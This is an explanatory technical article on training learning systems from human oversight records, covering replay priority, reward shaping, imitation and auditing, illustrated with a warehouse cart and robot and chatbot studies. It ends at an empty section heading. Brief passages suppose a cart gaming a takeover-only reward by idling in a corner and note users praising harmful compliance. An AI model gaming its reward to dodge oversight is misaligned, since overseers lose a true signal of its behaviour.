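# Using human oversight data in training: replay, auxiliary objectives, reward shaping and corrections as examples

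## What is human oversight data, and how can it change a learning system?

Human oversight data are the records that people leave when they supervise a learning system. For example, a safety driver might take the wheel from a self-driving car, a programmer might reject a coding assistant's proposed edit, or a chatbot user might press the thumbs-down button or rephrase a request. Developers can log any of these events and use the logs in training.

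Records of human oversight can change a learning system slightly or substantially. The mildest methods use them only to choose which past experience the system trains on again. Others make the records part or all of the training objective, or take actions from them for the system to imitate. Most of these methods come from work on robots and driving agents, where a person can physically take control. Language models now produce such records in bulk. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and AI agents, some from the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

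### The kinds of record

The simplest record is an approval or refusal of one piece of behaviour. A rating gives the behaviour a number, such as one to five stars. A comparison records only which of two behaviours a person judged better. People generally find comparisons easier to give than ratings, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though each comparison provides rather little information.

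An intervention is the event of a person stopping the system or taking control from it. A correction is what the person did or said instead of what the system did. The two often arrive together but need not: an emergency stop is an intervention with no correction in it, and an editor who rewrites a chatbot's draft an hour later leaves a correction with no intervention. (Usage varies. Kaufmann and colleagues draw the line by timing, so that an intervention happens while the system acts and a correction afterwards. Their reason is a good one: after a takeover, nobody can observe how the system's own attempt would have ended.)

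People also give implicit signals while pursuing something else. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts feedback in chat logs into five kinds: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining the fix, asking for missing information, and praising the answer. The company behind the code editor Cursor tracks whether an agent's edit stays in the codebase and whether the user follows up with a dissatisfied message. Some of these signals reflect only one person's taste, so they are no reason to change the answers everyone gets. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan.

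Each of these records can be treated as a choice from a set of options, a formalism that *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies to several of them. A person rating a recorded run chooses a number within a range, and a person comparing runs chooses one of two. A person correcting a run chooses one change out of all possible changes, and that choice can reveal far more about what they wanted.

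A raw record must be translated before it can serve as a training signal. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes this translation as φ: m → (T, v), from a measurement m to a target T, the behaviour that the feedback is about, and a value v. The translation is trivial for a star rating on a single answer. It is harder for a takeover, because the fault could lie in the last action, the ten before it, or the whole trip. Silence also needs translating, since people who volunteer feedback may stay silent either because they agree or because they have stopped watching.

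### Basic concepts, on a warehouse cart

Suppose a self-driving cart carries goods from a loading dock to the shelves of a warehouse. It logs 10,000 steps. A worker watches and takes over 50 times, for 10 steps each time, so 500 steps are the worker's and 9,500 are the cart's. Real logs can also contain both kinds of steps. In a study of people supervising simulated robots, *Q-OIL* (2026) kept the full runs, including the robot's autonomous actions and the actions of the people who took over.

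The cart's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. The usual notation is π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. The reward is the number that training pushes the system to collect as much of as possible over time; let it be 1 for a completed delivery and 0 at every other step. Distant rewards normally count for less than near ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay, so that a run is worth

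r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a delivery 40 steps away is worth 0.99⁴⁰ now, or about 0.67.

The action value, Q(s, a), is the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given state:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

E is the average over everything that might happen next if the cart keeps following its policy. Suppose a pallet juts into aisle 7. Squeezing past it gets the cart to its shelf in 40 steps, but one time in ten the cart jams and the delivery never arrives. A detour takes 60 steps and always works. The action value of squeezing past is 0.9 × 0.99⁴⁰, about 0.60, and that of the detour is 0.99⁶⁰, about 0.55. A cart that picks the highest action value will squeeze past. The worker has seen this scrape pallets, so she takes over. The cart's reward doesn't include scraped pallets, so squeezing past was not a mistake under that reward.

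Systems of this kind usually train a neural network to estimate action values, making many passes over old experience. A replay buffer stores that experience, and each stored step has a replay priority, a weight that sets how often training draws it. If step i has priority pᵢ, training draws it with probability pᵢ / Σp. With equal priorities, the worker's 500 steps make up 5% of the draws.

Learning from those 500 steps is off-policy learning, because they came from the worker's policy rather than the cart's. The cart's own older steps are also off-policy if the cart has changed since. An on-policy method trains only on what the current policy has just produced. Kaufmann and colleagues write that on-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training learns more from each step by reusing it. An oversight log is mostly old experience, and much of its valuable data came from a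 person, so replaying it calls for an off-policy method.

For a chatbot there is no delivery to count. Developers therefore often train a reward model on human judgments and let it score outputs during training. With comparisons, the standard recipe gives each output a score R and assumes that people prefer output 1 to output 2 with probability

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an option that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

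A human-feedback model, written Ĥ(s, a), predicts the feedback a person would give to action a in state s. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) distinguishes this feedback from reward. A reward covers only one step, so the system has to add up future rewards itself, whereas a trainer who calls an action good has already considered where it leads. The paper's framework, TAMER, therefore picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, without adding up future feedback. It also skips the update whenever the trainer is silent, since the trainer may not be paying attention.

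### Six uses of the same log entry

The entry below is from the moment the worker steps in at the gap. Its right-hand column marks which fields each use would need.

| Field | Step 4,210 | Uses that need it |
|---|---|---|
| State | Aisle 7, loaded, pallet jutting out one metre ahead | All six |
| Action the cart proposed | Continue through the gap | Predicting the overseer; steering choices |
| Action carried out | Brake and reverse | Rehearsal; adding to the reward; replacing the reward; copying |
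| Who is in control | Worker (takeover begins) | All six |
| Task reward | 0 | Rehearsal; adding to the reward |
| Next state | Aisle 7, backing away from the pallet | Rehearsal; adding to the reward; replacing the reward |

The uses run roughly from less to more direct. A stronger use lets the data change behaviour more directly, or under more optimisation, and is harder to undo. It also requires better evidence.

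Replay is the least direct method. Developers have the cart replay the steps around a takeover more often and leave the reward alone. At the gap in aisle 7, this changes nothing as long as the cart's estimates are right, because squeezing past really does earn more under the cart's reward. Replay can only correct a wrong estimate. At a tighter gap, where the cart jams three times in ten, squeezing past is worth 0.47. If the cart has hardly ever tried the detour and estimates its value at 0.40, it will squeeze past here as well, until enough replay of the worker's detours raises the estimate to 0.55. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which presents a method for training robots with a person standing by, points out that using corrections only as replay data ignores the judgment behind the intervention, which is that the person wanted the robot to behave differently.

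The cart's network can learn indirectly from the worker's judgment by predicting what the worker will do. This prediction is an auxiliary objective, an extra task trained alongside the main one, such as estimating the chance that the worker takes over within the next few steps. Training then minimises L_task + λL_predict, where λ sets the weight of the extra task. Neither term rewards the cart for avoiding takeovers. The driving changes only because both tasks share the same network, and features that help to predict a takeover may also help with steering.

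Developers can also steer choices by using the prediction when the system acts, for instance by picking the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a). If the worker's predicted feedback is −1 for squeezing past and 0 for the detour, and β is 0.1, then at the gap in aisle 7 squeezing past scores 0.50 and the detour scores 0.55, so the cart takes the detour. Setting β back to zero immediately restores the old behaviour. Cursor describes a similar, simple approach for its commercial code editor, which is to train a separate model to predict whether the programmer will accept a suggestion. The editor can then hold back suggestions that are likely to be rejected, without changing the model that writes the code.

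The same 0.1 has greater consequences when it is part of the reward. The cart now loses 0.1 whenever a takeover occurs. Because the action it proposed at step 4,210 never ran, the designer may have to assign that loss to the previous step. At the gap, the result is much the same as with steering. But action values include future rewards, so the loss also lowers the value of entering aisle 7 and of the turn that leads there, and the cart may start to avoid the whole aisle. If the designer later removes this penalty, the cart has to relearn its action values.

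Replacing the reward goes further, because the cart no longer earns anything for deliveries. It gets −1 for each takeover and 0 otherwise. A cart that parks in a corner all day then gets a perfect score, unless the worker also takes over when it idles. Similarly, in chatbot training, the score from a learned reward model is often the main or only statement of the goal.

Using the data as examples to copy requires no reward. Each of the worker's 500 steps becomes a state-action pair, and training raises log π(a | s) for the worker's action in that state. This is the most direct use of the data in the sense that the record contains the action the cart should take next time.

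The order is only rough, partly because systems combine uses. Sirius, a robot system that *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes, treats a takeover both as an action to learn from and as evidence of how far people trust the robot, and reweights its stored experience accordingly. How heavily a system uses the data also matters at least as much as the kind of use. *BEE* (2026), another robot-training method, keeps every step in one buffer, copies the human-corrected stretches into a second, and draws half of each training batch from each buffer. On the cart's log, that scheme would raise the worker's share of the draws from 5% to 52.5%, and each of the worker's steps would be drawn 21 times as often as each of the cart's. Replaying the worker's steps that often could well change the cart's mistaken choice at the tighter gap. A penalty of 0.01 per takeover is nominally the stronger use, but the cart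 would still squeeze past at both gaps.

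## What do the records leave out or get wrong?

The worker in the warehouse took over from the cart 50 times. Suppose someone later checks the whole log and finds that the cart made or attempted 80 dangerous moves. The worker stopped 40 of them, and her other 10 takeovers were unnecessary. Her takeovers have a precision of 80% (40 of the 50 were needed) and a recall of 50% (she caught 40 of the 80). Without that check, a developer who has only the raw log doesn't know either figure.

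### Silence is not approval

The simplest way to turn the log into training labels is to mark each move the worker stopped as bad and every other move as good. This labels 40 dangerous moves as good and 10 harmless ones as bad. The "good" label is still right 99.6% of the time, because 9,460 of the cart's 9,500 uninterrupted steps were harmless. But the method mislabels half of the dangerous moves, which are the ones that matter.

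Skipping the silent steps, as TAMER does, avoids false approvals. But TAMER's trainers also give praise, while the cart's worker gives no feedback except by taking over. Without the silent steps, the cart's data would contain 50 examples of bad moves and none of good ones, so a model that calls every move bad would fit the data perfectly.

Chatbot developers have the opposite problem when they learn from what users copy. A copied answer was probably useful, but an uncopied one may have been useful too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the recorded signal as

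Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer, T is 1 if the user acts on that opinion, and Y is 1 if the log contains a copy. T varies with the kind of conversation. People copy factual answers into documents but rarely copy casual chat, even when they enjoyed it. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure will therefore underrate casual chat.

The same thing happens with the cart when the worker sees some aisles better than others. Say the cart tried to squeeze past 80 pallets near her desk and 80 at the far end of the warehouse, and half the attempts in each place were dangerous. She took over in 36 of the 40 dangerous attempts nearby and 4 of the 40 at the far end. The log would show takeovers at 45% of the nearby pallets and 5% of the distant ones, and a model trained on it would predict that squeezing past is nine times as risky near the desk.

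If d is the chance that a move is dangerous and n is the chance that the worker stops a dangerous move, then the chance that an uninterrupted move was dangerous is

d(1 − n) / (1 − dn)

With d = 0.5, this comes to 9% near the desk (n = 0.9), where silence is good evidence, and 47% at the far end (n = 0.1), where it is almost worthless.

Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate Y* and another to estimate T, and use a formula of this kind to divide each silent case among its possible explanations. They prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased if those divisions are correct, but this condition is hard to meet. For example, a copy rate of 10% isn't enough to tell whether everyone liked the answer and one in ten copied it, or one in ten liked it and all of them copied it. Their experiments simulated the missing feedback from datasets with full labels, so they don't establish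 how well the method handles the silence of real users. The equation also assumes that every recorded signal is correct, so it can't account for the worker's 10 unnecessary takeovers.

### What people notice, and how few respond

People can only object to what they have seen. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to track where paid participants looked while they questioned chatbots. On average, the participants focused most on the early part of an answer, and some barely read the answer. People are therefore less likely to object to an error in the last paragraph than to the same error in the first.

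Far fewer people rate answers than read them. Chang and colleagues write that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and cite *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Neither paper measured this. *DRIFT* cites a May 2024 blog post from Nebuly, a company that sells feedback analysis to firms with chatbots. The blurb for a Nebuly talk, AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), gives a share of less than 1%. A post on another vendor's site, Miguelañez's *Feedback Collection UX*, also gives 1–3%, but of interactions rather than users. Someone who rates one chat in a hundred counts as a user who gives feedback, but 99 of her chats have no rating. The 1–3% figure is best treated as an industry rule of thumb.

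The few who respond are also unusual in that they often hold strong opinions, *DRIFT* notes. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a reward model that Meta trained on users' "Love" reactions mainly captured positive tone. Comments within the conversation are more common than button presses, but they are more often negative than positive. In the 88,920 conversations that *DRIFT* draws on, GPT-4 labelled about 12% as containing dissatisfaction and 5% as containing satisfaction. The other 83% or so have neither label, and a developer still has to decide how to interpret them.

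### Feedback is late, and relative to past behaviour

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual delay in human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The wheeled robot in the study chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made 6 to 24 more choices before its trainer pressed a button. Feedback attached to the latest action would often reward or penalize the wrong one. The researchers shifted each signal back by six steps and spread it over earlier steps with fading weights. In a chat, the delay can last whole turns. Liu and colleagues assumed each complaint was about the latest answer, but acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one.

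People also judge an action against what the system usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of that round was the same in all three groups, but its average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Only the "bad" group differed significantly from the other two.

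The researchers model such feedback as an advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the action values in state s, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. Suppose the worker, who cares about scraped pallets, values squeezing past at 0.30, waiting for someone to move the pallet at 0.45 and taking the detour at 0.55. While the cart always squeezes past, she would give waiting 0.45 − 0.30 = +0.15. Once the cart always takes the detour, she would give waiting 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, and she would give the detour 0 because it is no longer an improvement.

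A human-feedback model Ĥ(s, a) has no input for the policy. If it learned from both periods, it would average the two ratings of waiting and lower its estimate for the detour as the praise faded. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced this kind of failure with TAMER. They taught a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They then gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove forward, because that reward was smaller than the earlier total and lowered the estimate for staying.

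Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, so any positive signal makes the action more likely and a lack of feedback changes nothing. A trainer used it to teach the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, although the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to use it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the approach to deep neural networks. Old feedback still needs care with such a method, because a worker who praised version 3 of the cart for waiting might scold version 7 for waiting.

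### Fatigue and approval by habit

Trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this could be because the learner has improved or the trainer is tired. If the worker makes only 20 needed takeovers next month, the cart may have halved its dangerous moves to 40 while she still catches half, or it may still make 80 while she catches a quarter.

Approvals can similarly become uninformative. A programmer who has accepted twenty requests in a row from a coding agent may accept the next one without reading it. If one request in ten is bad, a careful reviewer who accepts 95% of the good requests and 10% of the bad ones ends up with about 1% bad requests among those she accepts. For a reviewer who accepts 99% of all requests, good or bad, the share is 10%, the same as before review. Both reviewers produce the same "approved" entries, and training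 on the second reviewer's entries teaches the agent that bad requests are fine.

Even paid raters do not always read answers carefully. The eye-tracking study required all 83 participants to give ratings, but Chang and colleagues removed 24 of them after checking how much of the answers they had viewed and reading the summaries they wrote. Chang and colleagues also found that reading behaviour helps predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, and one that also used gaze and mouse movements was right 64% of the time. That gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the most useful features using all the data, including the parts they later tested on. Without that selection the figure was 61%.

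### Could a model find the same errors without the user?

User feedback would be less valuable if models could find the same faults by themselves. To test this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took OpenAI's o3 model's answers to 500 difficult requests and had another model write four damaged versions of each, by reversing cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping a name or inverting a logical condition. In one example, a command that deletes inactive accounts from a database becomes one that deletes every account. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the 2,000 damaged answers with and without simulated user feedback. The researchers also ran the comparison on 1,000 real complaints from open chat logs.

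| Source of the error | Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaint | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaint | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every case, although the larger model found most of the planted errors without it. The results on real complaints are weaker evidence because an AI judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and it agreed poorly with human annotation on these (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.81 for the planted errors). The measure also favours revisions written with the complaint in view, since the judge checks for that same complaint.

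Liu and colleagues had reached a less hopeful conclusion in 2025. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once without it, and scored both rewrites with a reward model. On one of their two datasets, the rewrite based on the complaint scored higher only 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% when it was not. Training on such rewrites helped with short benchmark questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

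Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the automatic judges. They selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong AI judge to choose between the two revisions. On planted errors, it chose the fixed answer 54.6% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 80.9% for Qwen's. On real complaints, the figures were 34% and 54%, but these depend on the less reliable labels. A judge that overlooks real fixes could well explain the 48% result. It explains the training results less easily, since those come from new questions that nobody had complained about, and a model may learn little about new questions even from a complaint that is good evidence about one answer.

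Some of the noise is in the records themselves. Liu and colleagues wrote prompts to detect user feedback automatically, but in fully annotated conversations the best one detected only 36% of the user turns that contained feedback. They also found users praising models for complying with harmful requests, so training on even sincere approval can reinforce the wrong behavior.

### What a usable log contains

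Developers can repair many of these defects only if they record the circumstances along with the feedback. For the takeover in aisle 7, a usable log would include:

| What to record | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseer could see | Aisle 7 in view, far end hidden | A danger she could not see counts as one she accepted |
| What the system intended | Continue through the gap | The bad move disappears from the data |
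| What it executed | Brake and reverse | The cart gets credit for the worker's action |
| Who was watching, and when | Worker 3, at her desk from 10:40 to 11:00 | Silence from an empty chair counts as approval |
| Which version of the policy was running | Version 7 | Praise for an improvement looks like praise for the action |
| The chance that someone reviews the step later | 10% | Nobody can correct for uneven review |

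The first row also matters when the overseer knows more than the system. *DICE* (Pal, Ji and Srihari, 2026) studied AI tutors that have to decide whether to step in while a student solves a maths problem. The people and models that label training examples for such tutors can usually see the correct answer, which makes stepping in look justified even when the student would have managed alone. *DICE* measured the need for each intervention by simulating what the student did next with and without it, then comparing the progress. Nearly half of the interventions brought no benefit or did harm. AI models played the students and judged their progress, so the share among real students could differ. A warehouse could find the 10 unnecessary takeovers the same way, by running a simulator forward from each takeover with and without the worker.

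Detailed logs reduce privacy. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent. Recording only which screen was open and whether anyone was at the desk is less intrusive, and in many cases it is enough to tell approval from absence.

### Random audits

Even a complete log does not show how many dangerous moves the worker missed. To find out, someone has to examine a random sample of the steps she let pass. Reviewers who follow up only crashes and complaints learn mostly about cases that already drew attention.

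Suppose the reviewers draw 950 of the 9,500 uninterrupted steps at random. On average they will find 4 of the 40 missed dangers. Each step had a 10% chance of review, so each missed danger they find represents ten, and the estimate is 40. Together with the 40 needed takeovers, this gives the recall of 50%. But a single audit is imprecise. The reviewers could easily find 2 or 6 missed dangers instead of 4, which would put the estimated recall at 67% or 40%.

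They can get a more precise estimate by reviewing a larger share of the steps where they expect misses. If 1,000 of the 9,500 steps were at the far end of the warehouse, they could review 500 of those and 450 of the rest. Each missed danger they find at the far end then counts as 2, and each one they find elsewhere counts as about 19. If 36 of the 40 missed dangers are at the far end, as in the earlier example, this cuts the standard error from about 19 misses to about 10 for the same number of reviews. The log should include each step's chance of review because the weights depend on it.

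The audit also gives developers a set of moves that someone has checked and found harmless, which the takeovers could not provide. Developers can use it to estimate n separately for each part of the warehouse and work out how strongly the absence of a takeover there suggests that a move was safe. Reviewers miss dangerous moves too, so it helps to mix in some that are already known and count how many they catch. Reviewers should also judge each step before seeing how it turned out, since hindsight can make an intervention look more necessary than it was.

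Even if an audit finds nothing, the worker may have missed many dangerous moves. If the worker had missed 28, a random audit of 10% of the steps would still find none of them about one time in twenty.

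## What changes if the records only decide which experience is rehearsed?

Even a log with missed dangers and unnecessary takeovers can help developers choose which stored steps the cart should train on again. Mistakes in the log do less harm here than they would as labels. Training would rehearse the worker's 10 unnecessary takeovers too often, but it wouldn't label the cart's own moves there as bad.

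### Drawing surprising steps more often

The standard method, which Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, favours the steps that the system predicts worst. Suppose action a in state s brings a reward r and leads to state s′. The prediction error is

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The first two terms are the reward and the discounted value of the best next action a′. Their sum estimates what the action turned out to be worth. If the cart's estimated value for squeezing past is 0.60 and the cart jams at once, the run ends with no reward and δ is −0.60.

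The priority of step i is the size of its error plus a small constant ε, and training draws the step with probability P(i):

pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

Because of the constant, even a perfectly predicted step can still be drawn. The exponent α sets how strongly priority affects the chance of a draw. At α = 0 every step has the same chance, and at α = 0.6 a step with ten times the priority of another is drawn about four times as often. New steps have no known error, so they enter at the highest priority in the buffer. Each time training draws a step, it recalculates the error and updates the priority.

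Choosing what to replay helps most when informative steps are rare. Schaul and colleagues built a toy task in which an agent must pick the right action n times in a row to earn any reward. Random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the buffer fills with near-identical failures. Replaying by prediction error cut the number of updates needed by orders of magnitude. On 57 Atari games, the same method roughly doubled a strong agent's learning speed and raised its median score from 111% to 128%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human play.

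### Correcting for the uneven draws

Drawing by error also distorts what the system learns. Suppose the cart has stored 100 attempts to squeeze past in aisle 7, each simplified to one item with its final outcome. Of these, 90 ended in deliveries worth 0.67 and 10 in jams worth 0. The correct estimate is the average, 0.60. A delivery differs from it by 0.07 and a jam by 0.60, so with α = 1 training draws each jam nine times as often as each delivery. Jams then make up half of the draws instead of a tenth. The estimate falls, which changes the errors, and it settles at about 0.50, the value that would be correct if the cart jammed one time in four.

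The detour is worth 0.55, so the cart now takes it. The worker wanted that, but the cart does it because it overestimates jams. It still has no information about scraped pallets.

Schaul and colleagues correct this with importance weights. If the buffer holds N steps, training multiplies the update from step i by

wᵢ = (1/N × 1/P(i))^β

after dividing all the weights by the largest one. With β = 1 the correction is complete. Each jam comes up nine times as often as a delivery but counts one ninth as much, and the estimate returns to 0.60. With β = 0 there is no correction. The researchers start β at 0.4 or 0.5 and raise it to 1 by the end of training. Their reasoning is that the estimates shift constantly early on anyway, so a small bias matters mainly near the end.

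Priorities are still useful under full correction because the network gets many small updates from a surprising step instead of a few large ones, which can disrupt a neural network. The same formulas now appear in work on language models, such as *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Giving human steps a larger share

Priority can also depend on who produced a step, as Schaul and colleagues suggested. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) did this by setting ε to 1.0 for steps from a human player and 0.001 for their Atari agent's own steps, with α = 0.4. Among steps the agent already predicts perfectly, it therefore replays a human step about 16 times as often as one of its own. If both steps have an error of 1, the ratio is only 1.3. The agent never overwrites human steps, but it eventually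 replaces its own old steps with new ones.

Hester and colleagues' agent beat a similar one without demonstrations over the first million steps in 41 of 42 games. This gain can't be credited to replay alone, because they also trained the agent to imitate the human player. On the two games where they compared methods, agents that replayed the same demonstrations without an imitation term did much worse. This is fairly strong evidence that putting human data in the replay buffer may not be enough, at least when they cover few of the possible actions.

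A simpler scheme fixes the human share of every batch. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) draw half of each batch from older data, which can be human demonstrations or another agent's runs, and half from the agent's new experience. Their method, RLPD, matched or beat the best earlier results on 21 simulated tasks. It also did better than loading the old data into a single buffer at the start, an approach that limited improvement when the old data were plentiful but mediocre. The share made little difference on most tasks, although training only on the old data failed.

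HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms while a person stands ready to take over, builds on RLPD. According to *UniIntervene++*, it stores each correction in both buffers, as *BEE* does. On the cart's log, with 500 human steps and 9,500 machine steps, the schemes compare as follows:

| How training fills a batch of 256 | Worker's steps in the batch | Draws per worker's step, relative to a cart's step |
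|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from one buffer | 13 | 1 |
| Half from each of two separate buffers | 128 | 19 |
| Half from each, with the worker's steps in both | 134 | 21 |

RLPD uses no importance weights, so the worker's steps would also make up half of what the cart learns from. The human share can rise when people intervene often. In the *UniIntervene++* experiments, HIL-SERL succeeded in 84% of trials across five tasks, with a human intervention rate of 54%. If 54% of the steps in the online half of each batch are human and the other half is entirely human, people supply about 77% of the batch.

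A fixed share treats every human step alike. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises RLPD for this, because random draws can miss important steps and use updates on redundant ones.

### Favouring corrections that improve on the policy

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, give more priority to human actions that look better than the agent's own. For steps under human control, the priority is

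p = |δ| + ε + exp[Q(s, human action) − Q(s, policy action)]

Both Q terms come from the agent's current action values. The exponential adds 1 to the priority if the two actions look equally good, 7.4 if the human action looks 2 points better, and 0.14 if it looks 2 points worse. The priority therefore changes as the agent improves, and the agent should gradually rehearse poor human actions less often.

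How much the bonus varies under this rule depends on the size of the rewards. Wu and colleagues gave +10 for finishing and −10 for a crash, so values could differ by several points. The cart's values lie between 0 and 1. At the tighter gap, where the cart values squeezing past at 0.47 and wrongly values the detour at 0.40, the worker's detour would get a bonus of 0.93. Once the cart had learned the detour's true value of 0.55, the bonus would be 1.08. Both are close to a flat bonus of 1, so a developer would have to rescale the difference in values first.

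The researchers tested the rule on two tasks in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one, the agent controlled the pedals of a car that had to turn left onto a main road among drivers who never gave way. In the other, the agent steered through dense highway traffic. In these comparisons, a model trained to imitate a human driver replaced human supervisors. It took over under the same conditions for every agent, which makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't reproduce the inattention and fatigue of real supervisors.

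All the agents used the same underlying learning algorithm, TD3. One baseline had no human guidance. The other main baselines, IA-TD3 and HI-TD3, learned from takeovers but used ordinary prioritised replay. In the left-turn task, the new agent needed fewer than 50 episodes to reach the best average reward of any baseline, which Wu and colleagues count as a gain in learning efficiency of over 700%. In the highway task it needed 220 episodes to match the baselines' best distance, a gain of over 120%. They then tested each trained agent 50 times per scenario and measured how far it drove before finishing or crashing:

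| Driver | Use of takeovers | Left turn (m) | Highway (m) | Highway, more varied traffic (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' agent | Imitation, penalty, new priority rule | 21.28 ± 0.02 | 80.15 ± 0.08 | 77.29 ± 11.55 |
| IA-TD3 | Imitation, penalty, ordinary priority | 20.37 ± 2.58 | 79.26 ± 5.90 | 78.39 ± 7.66 |
| HI-TD3 | Penalty, ordinary priority | 20.87 ± 1.76 | 76.27 ± 16.00 | 73.57 ± 18.49 |
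| Model of the human | Not applicable | 20.70 ± 1.82 | 80.11 ± 0.07 | 75.15 ± 15.20 |

The comparison with IA-TD3 is the most informative about replay, since both agents imitate human actions and lose reward when a takeover begins. The new rule clearly sped up learning. Its benefit after training was smaller, because all the agents came close to the maximum distances of about 21 and 80 metres. The new agent was much more consistent on the two original tasks, but IA-TD3 drove slightly further on average in the more varied highway traffic.

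Wu and colleagues also varied the priority rule. Using prediction error alone, with double weight on human steps, gave faster early learning but a worse final result. With the exponential term alone, the agent learned more slowly, probably because the term relies on action values that are unreliable at first, but it reached a better final result. Combining the two worked best. A single buffer also worked better than separate human and machine buffers, perhaps because it let the share of human data vary from batch to batch.

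In another test, they replaced a third of the human model's actions with random ones. Their agent's distances barely changed, while IA-TD3's fell 2.1% on average and HI-TD3's rose 3.6%. Random actions are unlikely to have helped HI-TD3, so differences of a few percent here may well be noise.

(Readers of the paper should note that it describes β the other way round from Schaul and colleagues, with uniform sampling at β = 0 and non-uniform sampling at β = 1. In the original method, β changes the weights and not the draws, and 1 means full correction.)

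### Leaving some human steps out

More rehearsal of human steps isn't always better. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *E2HiL*, train robot arms with HIL-SERL's kind of half-and-half batches but exclude some steps from the policy update. They choose these steps by their estimated effect on the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices:

H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

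A cart that picks each of three actions equally often has an entropy of 1.10, and one that picks a single action 98% of the time has an entropy of about 0.11. If entropy collapses early, the cart stops trying other actions before it has found a good one.

For each stored step, the method samples eight actions from the current policy and estimates the effect on entropy as

c = −η Cov(log π(a | s), π(a | s) A(s, a))

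Here η is the learning rate, Cov is the covariance across the sampled actions, and A is a version of the advantage that also counts entropy. Entropy falls fastest when the actions the policy already prefers also have the highest advantage. In each batch, the policy update uses only the steps whose effect lies between the 5th and 90th percentiles in size. The network that estimates action values still trains on every step.

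On six tasks with one robot arm, adding this selection to HIL-SERL raised the average success rate from 66.7% to 84.2% and lowered the human intervention rate from 59.4% to 50.0%. Most of the dropped steps were human interventions. Some lay outside the area where the robot needed to work, and others repeated situations it had already seen. In a block-insertion task, neither ordinary prioritised replay nor dropping the same number of steps at random gave a comparable improvement.

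The two systems faced different problems, which may be why these results seem to conflict with Wu and colleagues'. Wu and colleagues worried that a small amount of human guidance would get lost among the agent's own steps. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, people already controlled at least half the steps, and human steps had a far larger estimated effect on entropy than the robot's own. A developer should probably measure the human share of the batches before increasing it.

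### When rehearsal does harm

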